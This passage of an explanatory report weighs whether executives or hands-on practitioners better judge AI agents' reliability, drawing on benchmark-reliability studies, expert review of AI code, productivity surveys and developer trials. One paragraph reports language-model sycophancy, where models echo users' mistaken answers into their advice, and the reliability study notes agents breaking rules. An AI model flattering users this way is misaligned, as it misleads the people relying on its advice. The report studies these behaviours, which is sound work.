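| The AI was wrong and the person switched to its answer | 40.2% | 32.3% |
| The AI was right and the person switched to its answer | 51.0% | 47.1% |

People with AI experience were misled less often, but they also rejected more correct advice, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The study's overall rates imply that the AI was right in about 64 of every 100 disagreements. At the rates in the table, both groups would have answered about 54 of those 100 correctly. If they had always accepted the AI's suggestion, they would have answered about 64 correctly.

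Experience did matter when the AI explained itself in writing. People without AI experience switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). Experienced people switched 36.9% of the time when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right, so they were at least somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad. This may be the more relevant comparison for agents, since many present their work with a fluent written account of what they did.

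These comparisons are descriptive, and Spillner and colleagues had not planned them. They had noticed that participants often barely looked at the explanations, and reanalyzed the data to find out why. In nearly half the cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion. Participants also reported their own experience with AI, which could mean anything from asking a chatbot for recipes to building models.

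All of these studies compare people who already differ in their knowledge of AI, so they cannot show what teaching would achieve. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested how a short course in understanding and instructing AI affects sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong. When users included their own mistakes in a conversation, the mistakes spread into the AI's advice and made the users' final answers worse. After users took the course, the AI gave better advice and was less likely to copy their wrong answers directly, but their errors still spread into its advice.

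This problem could affect executives who use AI themselves instead of relying on demonstrations. A chief executive who asks a chatbot whether a plan to replace a department with agents will work may receive a polished version of their own assumptions. A practitioner can receive the same flattery but will notice sooner when the agents start to fail.

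## Measurements of agents from benchmark score to real use

How often practitioners run into failures depends on how well agents perform in real use, which benchmark scores predict only roughly. Researchers have measured AI systems at several stages between the benchmark and the customer, and the results usually look less impressive at the later stages. People in different jobs tend to see different stages, and these measurements show how wrong someone could be after seeing the figure from only one. They don't measure what people believe about the systems, so they cannot show whether executives are more optimistic than practitioners.

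| Stage | What counts as success | Who usually sees the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | One attempt passes a fixed test | Executives, buyers and the press |
| Repeated and varied runs | The system keeps succeeding when someone repeats or rewords the task | Researchers and engineers who test agents |
| Expert review | A qualified person accepts the work | The reviewer and perhaps a team leader |
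| Release and use | The work reaches customers, who use it | Product managers and executives |

The last column is a rough generalization across companies. Where it holds, executives see the beginning and end of the process but not the two middle stages, where people do most of the checking and repair.

### Running the same tasks again

Most agent benchmarks report a single accuracy figure from one run of each task under fixed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and then varied the conditions. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

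The agents worked on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. The table shows how the researchers tested each of their four dimensions of reliability and what they found.

| Dimension | Test | Result |
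|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Five rewordings of each instruction, tools that failed 20% of the time, and changed data formats | Most models coped with failed tools and new formats, but many did worse when the wording changed |
| Predictability | Agents rated their own confidence after each task | Calibration improved, but the ability to tell successes from failures improved only on τ-bench |
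| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules and rated the harm | The newest models broke far fewer rules |

The measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It is strict. If all five runs succeed, the score is 1. If one fails, *p* is 0.8 and the score falls to 0.36, and if two fail, it falls to 0.04. Luck raises the score slightly when there are only five runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every run should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly, and its average score would be 0.2.

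Rabanser and colleagues averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. The score rose only a little over 24 months of new models, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

They left safety out of the average because it would hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score can hide them too, since it combines how often an agent breaks rules with how much harm results. A manager who sees only a score of 0.96 cannot tell whether the agent breaks a rule on 16% of tasks, always with minor consequences, or on 4% of tasks, always with severe ones.

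Agents may fail much less often than they did two years ago, even though overall reliability has risen only slightly. Suppose an old agent always succeeds on 30 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 70. Its success rate is 30% and its consistency is a perfect 1. A new agent always succeeds on 60 of the tasks and succeeds in four runs out of five on the other 40. Its success rate is 92%, but its consistency is only 0.74. The new agent is less consistent because it usually succeeds on tasks that the old one always failed, but it is better for almost any purpose.

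This may help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models can approach a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs. Both explanations could be right.

The new agent's inconsistency still matters to someone deciding whether to remove human checks. With the old agent, a company could learn which 30 tasks to assign and leave them unchecked. With the new one, it could do that for 60 tasks, but someone would have to check all of the other 40 to find the eight or so that fail. An executive who knows only that accuracy has risen from 30% to 92% might expect almost no checking to be needed.

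Better calibration would help this executive estimate how many drafts will fail. A reviewer deciding which drafts to read depends more on how well the agent can tell its successes from its failures. On GAIA, some of the most recent models were worse at this than earlier ones.

Benchmark scores can also make agents look worse than they are. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues counted only the remaining 26, accuracy improved significantly for all agents. Agents also looked better calibrated, since the faulty key had marked some of their confident, correct answers as wrong.

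With those tasks removed, one of the two benchmarks is very small. The researchers also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and another set might have changed the results. They used a language model to judge safety, and they acknowledge that their choice of measures was subjective. The study does not cover the GPT-6 models that OpenAI released later in 2026, so its finding about consistency may not hold for current agents.

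### Easy questions asked several times

More recent models are still less consistent than their scores suggest, at least on questions chosen to expose their weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

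The questions come in families of four closely related versions, so the researchers can see whether a model that solves a problem once can solve it again and handle a slight variation. They report pass@4 and pass^4 for each family.

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one right answer per family | 100% |
| Consistently right within a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

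Repetition alone would produce much of the drop. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A reader who sees only "97%" would have to think of doing this calculation. The gap was far wider for weaker models, one of which found a right answer in nearly every family but was consistently right in only 18.6% of them.

One good answer to each kind of question could mislead a company that chooses a cheaper model for routine work. An executive who tries a few questions and an engineer who runs thousands could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

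Kelly and colleagues selected questions that were likely to cause trouble, so the scores do not show how often models fail at easy questions in general. Their approach was the opposite of a vendor's, which is to select successes for a demonstration. They started by collecting errors that people had shared widely on social media. They kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd coming from such a capable system.

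Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A firm whose agents read typed contracts has less reason to worry about these results than one whose agents read scanned forms or photographs of damage. The benchmark consists of single questions and answers, so it does not test agents, which can add errors when they use tools or catch errors by checking their work.

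### Whether experts accept the work

Both of these studies used tasks whose answers researchers could mark right or wrong. Professional work also has to satisfy someone who will be responsible for it. Programmers can measure the difference between these two standards because they have both automated tests and reviewers. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, counts a problem as solved if the agent's code change passes a set of tests. In the projects themselves, a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the software, also has to approve the change.

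In early 2026, researchers asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the automated tests. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they decided whether to accept it or ask for revisions.

Maintainers sometimes disagree with each other, so a rejection might reflect the reviewer more than the code. To account for this, the researchers also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate was 34/68, or 50%.

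Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average across the models, the test score was 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate. Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% comes from 47 human changes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% could therefore have an adjusted rate anywhere from 43% to 63%. The adjustment also depends on the assumption that maintainers are as likely to reject good work by an AI as by a person. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes, which shows that practitioners' judgments are an imperfect standard for measuring anyone else's.

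The researchers checked whether the result depended on how strict a yes-or-no decision is. They asked maintainers how close each change was to being acceptable, and counted any that was more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the gap between the AI changes' test scores and the share that met it remained about as wide. Maintainers also reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests, in case the tests were too harsh. They would have accepted a failed change on only one of 27 problems.

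The agents had just one attempt, while a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again, so the study measured how often the agents' first drafts were good enough. The researchers therefore do not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and they expect that better instructions could fix many of the faults. An executive who took the benchmark score as the share of problems solved without further work would have been much too optimistic, though it might have been about right as the share of problems the agent can help with.

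It's less clear whether the gap was growing. The models' test scores improved faster than their acceptance rates, by about 10 percentage points a year, but the evidence was weak. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a margin of error several times as large. All these models are now more than a year old.

Experts still find faults in the work of much stronger systems. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The company revised 14 others that same day and made more fixes later that month. Many of the results came with formal versions that let a computer check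 the proof. Legal and business documents have no equivalent, so a similar error in a contract would last until a careful reader found it.

### From more code to more software

Work can pass review without leading to a product that anyone uses. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined whether AI-assisted programming leads to such products, using data on 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI write much more code but do not release nearly as much additional software.

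The table combines three generations of tools. Each row includes the tools in the rows above it, because developers who adopted newer tools usually had the older ones too.

| AI tools adopted | Increase in coding activity | Increase in software releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code | About 40% | 10% |
| Plus agents that work alongside the developer | About 140% | 20% |
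| Plus agents that work alone until they finish | About 180% | 30% |

The gap is even wider when measured in lines of code. Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the developers in the second row wrote 741% more lines and submitted 65% more changes for review, but made only 20% more releases.

The economists explain this by saying that code and human work are hard to substitute for each other. Someone still has to review the code, fit it into the rest of the program and distribute the result. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of the AI-assisted stages and the human work that follows. At an elasticity of 0, extra code would be useless without extra human work, while at a high elasticity, code could easily replace that work.

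A standard formula shows how much an elasticity of 0.25 limits the gains from extra code. Let *x* be the amount of code and *h* the amount of human work that follows, both starting at 1, and suppose for simplicity that they matter equally. Output is then (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3). If code rises by 180% and human work stays the same, *x* is 2.8 and output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by 26%.

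According to Huxiu, the number of new apps grew faster from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in the four app stores that the economists studied. Most of the additional apps had almost no users. They may have been worse than earlier apps, or people may have had no easy way to find them.

These findings don't show that the code was faulty. A company may release software on a fixed schedule however fast its programmers work, and a good app may fail because nobody hears about it. The study is therefore relevant mainly to the other mistake in Levie's argument, overestimating how much labor an agent saves, rather than to misjudging how often its work is sound.

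Evidence from code review bears more directly on reliability. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the economists could compare changes at new adopters with changes at firms that had not yet adopted the tools. Agents made programmers more productive, but review became a bottleneck, so the gains did not fully carry through to software output. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

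A distant decision-maker is likely to miss this kind of work. A chart of code written would show an executive a large success even as the reviewers' queue grew. However, the larger share of revisions does not prove that the agents' code was worse. Agents may have submitted larger changes, or reviewers may have looked harder at code they knew an AI had written.

Being close to one part of the work can also mislead. A programmer whose output has nearly tripled may believe that AI has transformed the company. An executive who knows less about the code but follows releases and sales can see that customers have received little more than before.

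### When experience goes out of date

A practitioner's accurate estimate of an agent's failure rate can also be out of date within a few months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents complete the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded about twice as often in October 2026 as in March.

| Estimated time a person would need | Completed without human help, March | Completed without human help, October |
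|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A researcher who tried agents on the shorter tasks in March, saw about three in four fail and stopped using them might still expect a 23% success rate in October. That estimate would be 23 points too low. The error would come from the researcher's own experience with real tasks, not from examples chosen by a vendor.

Using agents every day does not entirely solve the problem. Suppose another researcher gave agents the same number of tasks each month while their success rate rose steadily from 23% to 46%. Even if the researcher remembered every result, the average would be about 35%, 11 or 12 points below the October rate of 46%. To judge the current agents well, this researcher should give recent results more weight. The students in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment also gave recent results more weight, but this was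 a mistake because the odds of their gambles never changed.

The figures support Levie's advice to retry a failed project after six months. Agents still failed on more than half of the shorter tasks in October, however, so a retry may also fail.

The rise may also overstate how much the agents themselves improved. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success depended heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

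For example, if a third of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing this kind of code, the overall success rate would be 43%. If researchers then learned to assign more monitoring, making it two-thirds of the tasks, the rate would rise to 61% without any improvement in the agents. Conversely, if researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder tasks, the overall rate would understate the improvement.

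People close to the work learn what to delegate. A researcher who knows that agents are good at watching training runs and poor at writing this code can use them well at either overall rate, but an executive who hears only "46%" does not know which jobs to assign them.

The way OpenAI judges success adds further uncertainty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, says that an AI system classified the outcomes and that the analysis left out uncertain ones. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Work that looks finished but contains an unnoticed error might also count as a success. The time a person would need is also an estimate.

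The September report also found that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A success rate that includes those tasks is therefore more than double the rate for agents working without human help. The researchers who stepped in know which tasks these were, but a manager who receives a list of completed work may not.

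Users can remain dissatisfied even when agents' success rates double. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", or careless, low-quality output. By then, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from $600 in mid-August. People can use agents heavily and still complain about them often if the agents save enough time on the tasks they do well.

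Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. This is a looser standard than OpenAI's, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Tests and people's experience can go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. An executive relying on an old benchmark score and an engineer relying on an old bad experience can therefore both underestimate a new agent.

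Some lessons about agents may stay true longer than others. A lawyer who found last year that agents could not handle long contracts may well be wrong about this year's agents. But the lawyer may also have learned that an agent can do the same job well one day and badly the next, and Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that this was still true of models released up to mid-2026.

Rapid improvement can also make an unfounded, optimistic estimate more accurate over time. Suppose an executive watched a selected demonstration in March and concluded that OpenAI's agents would complete 60% of the two-to-four-hour tasks alone. That estimate was 37 percentage points too high at the time but only 14 points too high in October. By then, the executive was more accurate than the researcher who still expected 23%, despite having learned nothing more about the agents.

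## Surveys and forecasts compared across ranks and professions

Since late 2024, several surveys have asked people at different ranks the same questions about AI, and executives have usually given the more positive answers. Most of the questions concern time saved, success or productivity, not how often AI gets things right, and none of the surveys compares the answers with a measured success rate. A 2025 experiment with programmers did compare people's estimates with a measured result, but it measured speed rather than reliability.

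### Hours saved

One of the widest gaps comes from a survey by Section, a company that sells AI training and software. *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) covers 5,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees. The survey ran from 26 September to 3 November 2025, according to EMARKETER's *AI Doesn't Offer Substantial Time Savings for the Majority of Employees* (2026). It asked workers how much time AI saved them each week. The Wall Street Journal published the answers by rank, and Solis's *CEOs Say AI Is Making Work More Efficient* and Landymore's *Workers Say AI Is Useless* repeat most of the figures. The middle two rows of this table combine several answers.

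| Time saved per week | Non-managers | Top executives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 2% |
| Up to 4 hours | About 47% | About 22% |
| 4 to 12 hours | About 11% | 57% |
| More than 12 hours | 2% | 19% |

People answered about their own time, so both groups could be right. The two groups do different work, and AI helps with some kinds more than others. Section found that engineers typically saved four to eight hours a week, while customer-service staff saved none. Access to AI also differs, and employees who don't manage anyone were the least likely to have an AI tool or training from their company. A quarter of all respondents never used AI for work, compared with 2% of executives.

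The gap in time saved between leaders and staff is smaller among people who use AI regularly. BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 8,989 such people for *AI at Work* (2026). Among them, 60% of leaders, 52% of managers and 42% of frontline employees saved at least eight hours a week, a gap of 18 points between leaders and frontline employees. In Section's survey, 43% of executives and at most 13% of non-managers saved that much, a gap of at least 30 points. Staff who hardly used AI may account for much of Section's gap, though the surveys differ in other ways too.

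When AI saves one person time, it can also create work for someone else. Solis cites research by the software company Workday, which estimated that for every ten hours people gain from AI, they spend about four correcting and reworking its output. An executive who sends out an AI-written plan may truthfully report saving three hours, while five people each spend an hour fixing it. Solis argues that many executives never see this extra work because it does not show up clearly in their performance figures. Levie makes a similar point about the last mile.

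Even an accurate figure for time saved does not show how reliable the AI is. For example, two kinds of document might each take an hour to write by hand. For the first kind, 70% of AI drafts are sound and checking a draft takes ten minutes. If someone rewrites the bad drafts by hand, the average document takes 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 minutes, a saving of 32 minutes. For the second kind, 95% of drafts are sound but checking takes 50 minutes, so the average document takes 50 + 0.05 × 60 = 53 minutes. The saving is only 7 minutes, even though the AI is more reliable on these documents.

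### Whether adoption succeeded

In other surveys, respondents answer questions about their whole company, so differences in their own jobs should matter less. For *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, worked with the research firm Workplace Intelligence to survey 800 top executives and 800 employees in the United States in December 2024.

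| Statement about the company | Executives | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| It has been very successful in adopting and using generative AI over the past year | 75% | 45% |
| Its approach is well controlled and highly strategic | 73% | 47% |
| It has a generative AI strategy | 89% | 57% |
| Its people have a high level of AI literacy | 64% | 33% |

Executives should be more likely than their staff to know whether their company has an AI strategy, since they would have approved it, but the strategy may not be much use. In Writer's 2026 survey of 2,400 people, 75% of executives described their company's AI strategy as "more for show" than real guidance.

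"Successful" is also vague. In the 2025 survey, 34% of executives called AI adoption at their company a massive disappointment. If the same people answered both questions, at least 9% called it both very successful and a massive disappointment. They may have meant that many people used the tools but the company earned little from them. Only about a third of executives reported a significant return in productivity, savings or revenue.

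At the companies that invested most in AI, 94% of respondents called adoption very successful, compared with 54% at those that invested least. Writer, which sells AI, concludes that larger investments bring better results. The survey cannot distinguish this from another explanation, based on MacKenzie's account of commitment, that people who have spent heavily on a technology are reluctant to see it as a failure.

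Employees have their own reasons to give biased answers. In the same survey, 31% admitted to working against their company's AI strategy, and about one in ten admitted to acts such as refusing to use AI output or tampering with performance figures to make AI look worse. Asked why, 28% of these employees said they did not want AI to take over their job, and another 28% said the company's tools were poor. Fear and honest criticism were equally common, so a manager who hears that a tool is bad may not know which one prompted the complaint. The fear has some basis, since 60% of companies in Writer's 2026 survey planned to lay off employees who would not adopt AI.

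A later edition of Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (June 2026) surveyed 5,026 American workers about how far AI had spread at their companies. Among top executives, 57% said it was widely integrated into how people work, compared with 18% of non-managers. If the two groups came from similar companies, at least one was wrong. Other answers support the non-managers' view, since only 16% of all workers used a tool that can act as an agent and 13% had automated any of their work. But executives may have judged from their own surroundings, as they were more than twice as likely as non-managers to have access to agent tools and five times as likely to have had training in them.

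Fewer than 10% of the workers could say roughly what an AI agent is, so many people who answer survey questions about "agents" may be thinking of chatbots.

### What executives and employees expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists from central banks and universities, provides a stronger comparison. It surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees in December. The executives were unpaid, and central-bank staff verified the identities of those in the United States. Both precautions reduce the risk of impostors, who by one estimate can make up as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives.

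| | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on productivity over the next three years | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Effect of AI on employment over the next three years | −1.2% | +0.5% |
| Own use of AI at work | 1.7 hours a week | 1.8 hours a week |

Executives expected larger productivity gains than employees did, as Levie's argument would predict. But they reported smaller gains than employees over the previous three years, and about nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity at their firm in that time. If executives simply overrated AI, they should have been more positive than employees on both questions.

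The averages also don't show how much executives differ. People chose from five answers, such as a rise of less than 5% or more than 5%, and the researchers converted these into numbers. Across the four countries, executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% on average, but 60% expected no change. The 12% who expected a rise of more than 5% account for about 0.9 of those 1.4 points.

Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, which a firm can raise by selling the same amount with fewer people. Multiplying the productivity and employment forecasts gives a rough estimate of the change in total sales that each group expected. The executives' figures imply a rise of about 1.1% (1.023 × 0.988), and the employees' figures about 1.4% (1.009 × 1.005). The groups therefore expected similar sales growth from AI and disagreed mainly about how many people their firms would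 employ.

Executives have a clear advantage in predicting employment, because they decide whom to hire and dismiss. Nicholas Bloom, one of the study's economists, gave two explanations for the gap in a talk reported by Zillman (2026) in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They’re hardly using it themselves*. Either employees are realistic and their bosses "have drunk the Kool Aid", or employees "don't see the full picture". Bloom leans towards the second. He described an executive who heard employees discuss how AI could make their work more efficient, and who then wondered whether to get rid of an employee or reshape the whole division. Such an executive could predict job cuts correctly and still be wrong about how well AI will do the work.

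Yotzov and colleagues also argue that executives are generally good forecasters, because their predictions of sales and employment closely track what happens a year later. In one national panel, when one executive expected sales to grow 10 points faster than another did, the actual difference averaged about 5 points. The forecasts were informative but too extreme. They also covered familiar quantities over a single year, so they are weak evidence that executives' three-year forecasts about a new technology will be accurate.

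Zillman points out that the executives and employees did not necessarily work at the same firms. Some of the gap could therefore reflect differences between employers.

### Trust and accuracy

Few surveys cover reliability itself. One that does is Dataiku (2025), for which the Harris Poll surveyed 812 "data leaders" (senior people responsible for data and AI) at large companies in eight countries. Among them, 68% said executives overestimate AI's accuracy, and 73% said top executives underestimate how hard it is to make AI reliable before deploying it.

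These answers support Levie's claim more directly than any figure for hours saved. However, they show what one group thinks of another, and nobody asked the executives to estimate an accuracy rate. The data leaders also have a reason to call their bosses' expectations unrealistic, since 56% said they were the most likely to be blamed if AI caused losses. They ranged from directors to top executives, so they were not ordinary practitioners, and some belonged to the group they were criticizing.

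Many decision-makers say they are cautious. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core* reports a July 2025 survey of 603 people involved in their organizations' technology decisions, two-thirds of them senior managers, executives or board members. Respondents chose the answer that best described how far their organization trusted AI agents.

| Level of trust in agents | Share of respondents |
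|---|---|
| Fully trusts them to run core processes alone, from start to finish | 6% |
| Trusts them with supervised work or complex processes that are not core | 39% |
| Trusts them only with limited or routine tasks | 43% |
| Does not trust them with business operations | 8% |
| Don't know | 4% |

The core processes included everything from finding a supplier to paying the bill. Very few of these organizations let agents handle them, whereas an executive completely taken in by demonstrations presumably would. In May 2026, Dataiku (2026) published another Harris Poll, of 900 chief executives, and reported that many did not fully trust the AI systems that inform or make important decisions at their companies.

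Caution does not prove good judgment, however. Anyone who fully trusted the agents of July 2025 with a company's purchasing was probably too optimistic, and some who trusted them with supervised work may have been too. The question also asked about the organization's trust, not the respondent's own view, so an enthusiast at a cautious company could have reported low trust. Only 12% said their organization's risk controls were fully ready for agents in core processes, so some may have held back because their own controls weren't ready, whatever they thought of the agents.

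Survey results can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In its January 2026 report, Section found that 94% of top executives trusted AI's contributions. That could be consistent with the 6% in the Harvard Business Review survey, because the same person could trust AI to summarize a meeting but not to run the payroll. To compare ranks, researchers would have to ask people at each rank about the same task and the same level of supervision.

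The sponsors of these surveys sell solutions to the problems they report. Dataiku sells software for managing and governing AI. Amazon Web Services and Workato sponsored the Harvard Business Review survey, according to Fortune (2025). Kulp (2025) notes in *‘But is that real work?’* that Workato has an interest in promoting tools that coordinate agents. Like Box, these companies benefit when buyers believe that agents are promising but hard to trust. That interest may influence which questions they ask and which answers they put in the headline, though it does not make the figures false.

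### Forecasts checked against a result

Unlike the surveys, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared people's estimates with a measurement. The researchers worked at METR, the research organization whose tests of long tasks Ord and Zhao analyzed. They recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, which the programmers had worked on for five years on average.

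Before each task, the developer predicted how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. If they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the Claude models of early 2025. The researchers also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to forecast the effect, paying them for accuracy. At the end, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

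| Who made the estimate | Estimated change in time | Distance from the measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% less | 58 points |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 57 points |
| Developers, beforehand | 24% less | 43 points |
| Developers, afterward | 20% less | 39 points |
| **Measured result** | **19% more** | |

The estimates fit the claim about distance, since the people furthest from the work were the most optimistic and the developers became slightly less optimistic after doing the tasks. But most of the error was common to everyone. The economists' forecast was off by 58 points, only 15 more than the developers' forecast. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so all four estimates would have been at least 22 points too optimistic even if the true slowdown was only 2%.

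Knowing about AI did not help much either. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, gave almost the same forecast as the economists. The developers had an advantage over both because they knew the projects.

The economists and experts are only loosely comparable to decision-makers, because most of the economists were academics or doctoral students and the experts were not choosing tools for a company. The groups also answered different questions, since developers predicted times for individual tasks while the economists and experts predicted one overall ratio.

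The developers did not notice the slowdown, even though their own records of how long each task took contradicted their overall impression. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so no developer could compare the two directly. The slowdown became visible only when the researchers combined all the records. A manager with the same records could also have found it, without writing any code.

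The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times whether or not they used AI. They also noticed many of the AI's mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code. So a developer could know that the AI's first attempt usually needed work and still misjudge how long that work took, and the trial measured only how well they judged the time.

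Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might make slower work feel faster. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether this explained the slowdown.

The researchers also warned against applying the result to other settings. The developers knew their projects so well that an AI had little to add, and the projects were large and had strict standards. They thought AI might speed up people starting new projects or working with unfamiliar code.

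### Results since the slowdown

More recent estimates no longer show a slowdown. METR (2026) reported in February that it had begun a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are uncertain.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the gains, because developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to recruit people who liked using AI.

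Suppose a developer has two sets of tasks that would each take 100 hours without AI. AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks the developer submits to the study and 50% on the ones they hold back. The study would measure a saving of 4%, while the true saving across both sets would be 27%. Nobody knows the real figures for the missing tasks. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the measured speedup at about 6% overall and reaches 20% with assumptions that deliberately lean towards large gains.

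Some developers also ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task. As the tools improved, the method that had revealed the developers' mistake in 2025 became less reliable. According to the reanalysis, developers' estimates in the later experiment were again much higher than the measured speedup. But because so many of the most promising tasks were missing, the difference no longer shows that the developers were wrong.

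Later estimates are even higher but rest on weaker methods. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

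In a METR (2026) survey published in May, 349 technical workers reported a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Part of the gap may arise because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build a data dashboard in an afternoon instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs one.

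METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate. METR weakly favors this explanation but also considers whether its staff overcorrected or do work that benefits less from AI.

METR recommends that future surveys at AI companies ask managers or people who study productivity about employees' gains, rather than the employees themselves. It expects managers to give more grounded answers because managers are closer to decisions about whether AI tools are worth the money. This is nearly the opposite of Levie's advice, although METR's recommendation concerns the value of people's work, not how often an agent succeeds. METR has not yet tested whether managers' answers are more accurate.

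## Deployment decisions documented from both sides

Executives can answer a survey optimistically without consequences, but when they launch an AI system or cut jobs because of one, other people can check the results. The public record of three such decisions, by the US drug regulator, New York City and an Australian bank, includes both what leaders claimed and what staff or users found. By contrast, researchers in a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening measured the system's errors as well as its successes. Most of these systems answered questions or analyzed images and were not agents, so the cases are only indirect evidence about agents.

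### The FDA's assistant Elsa

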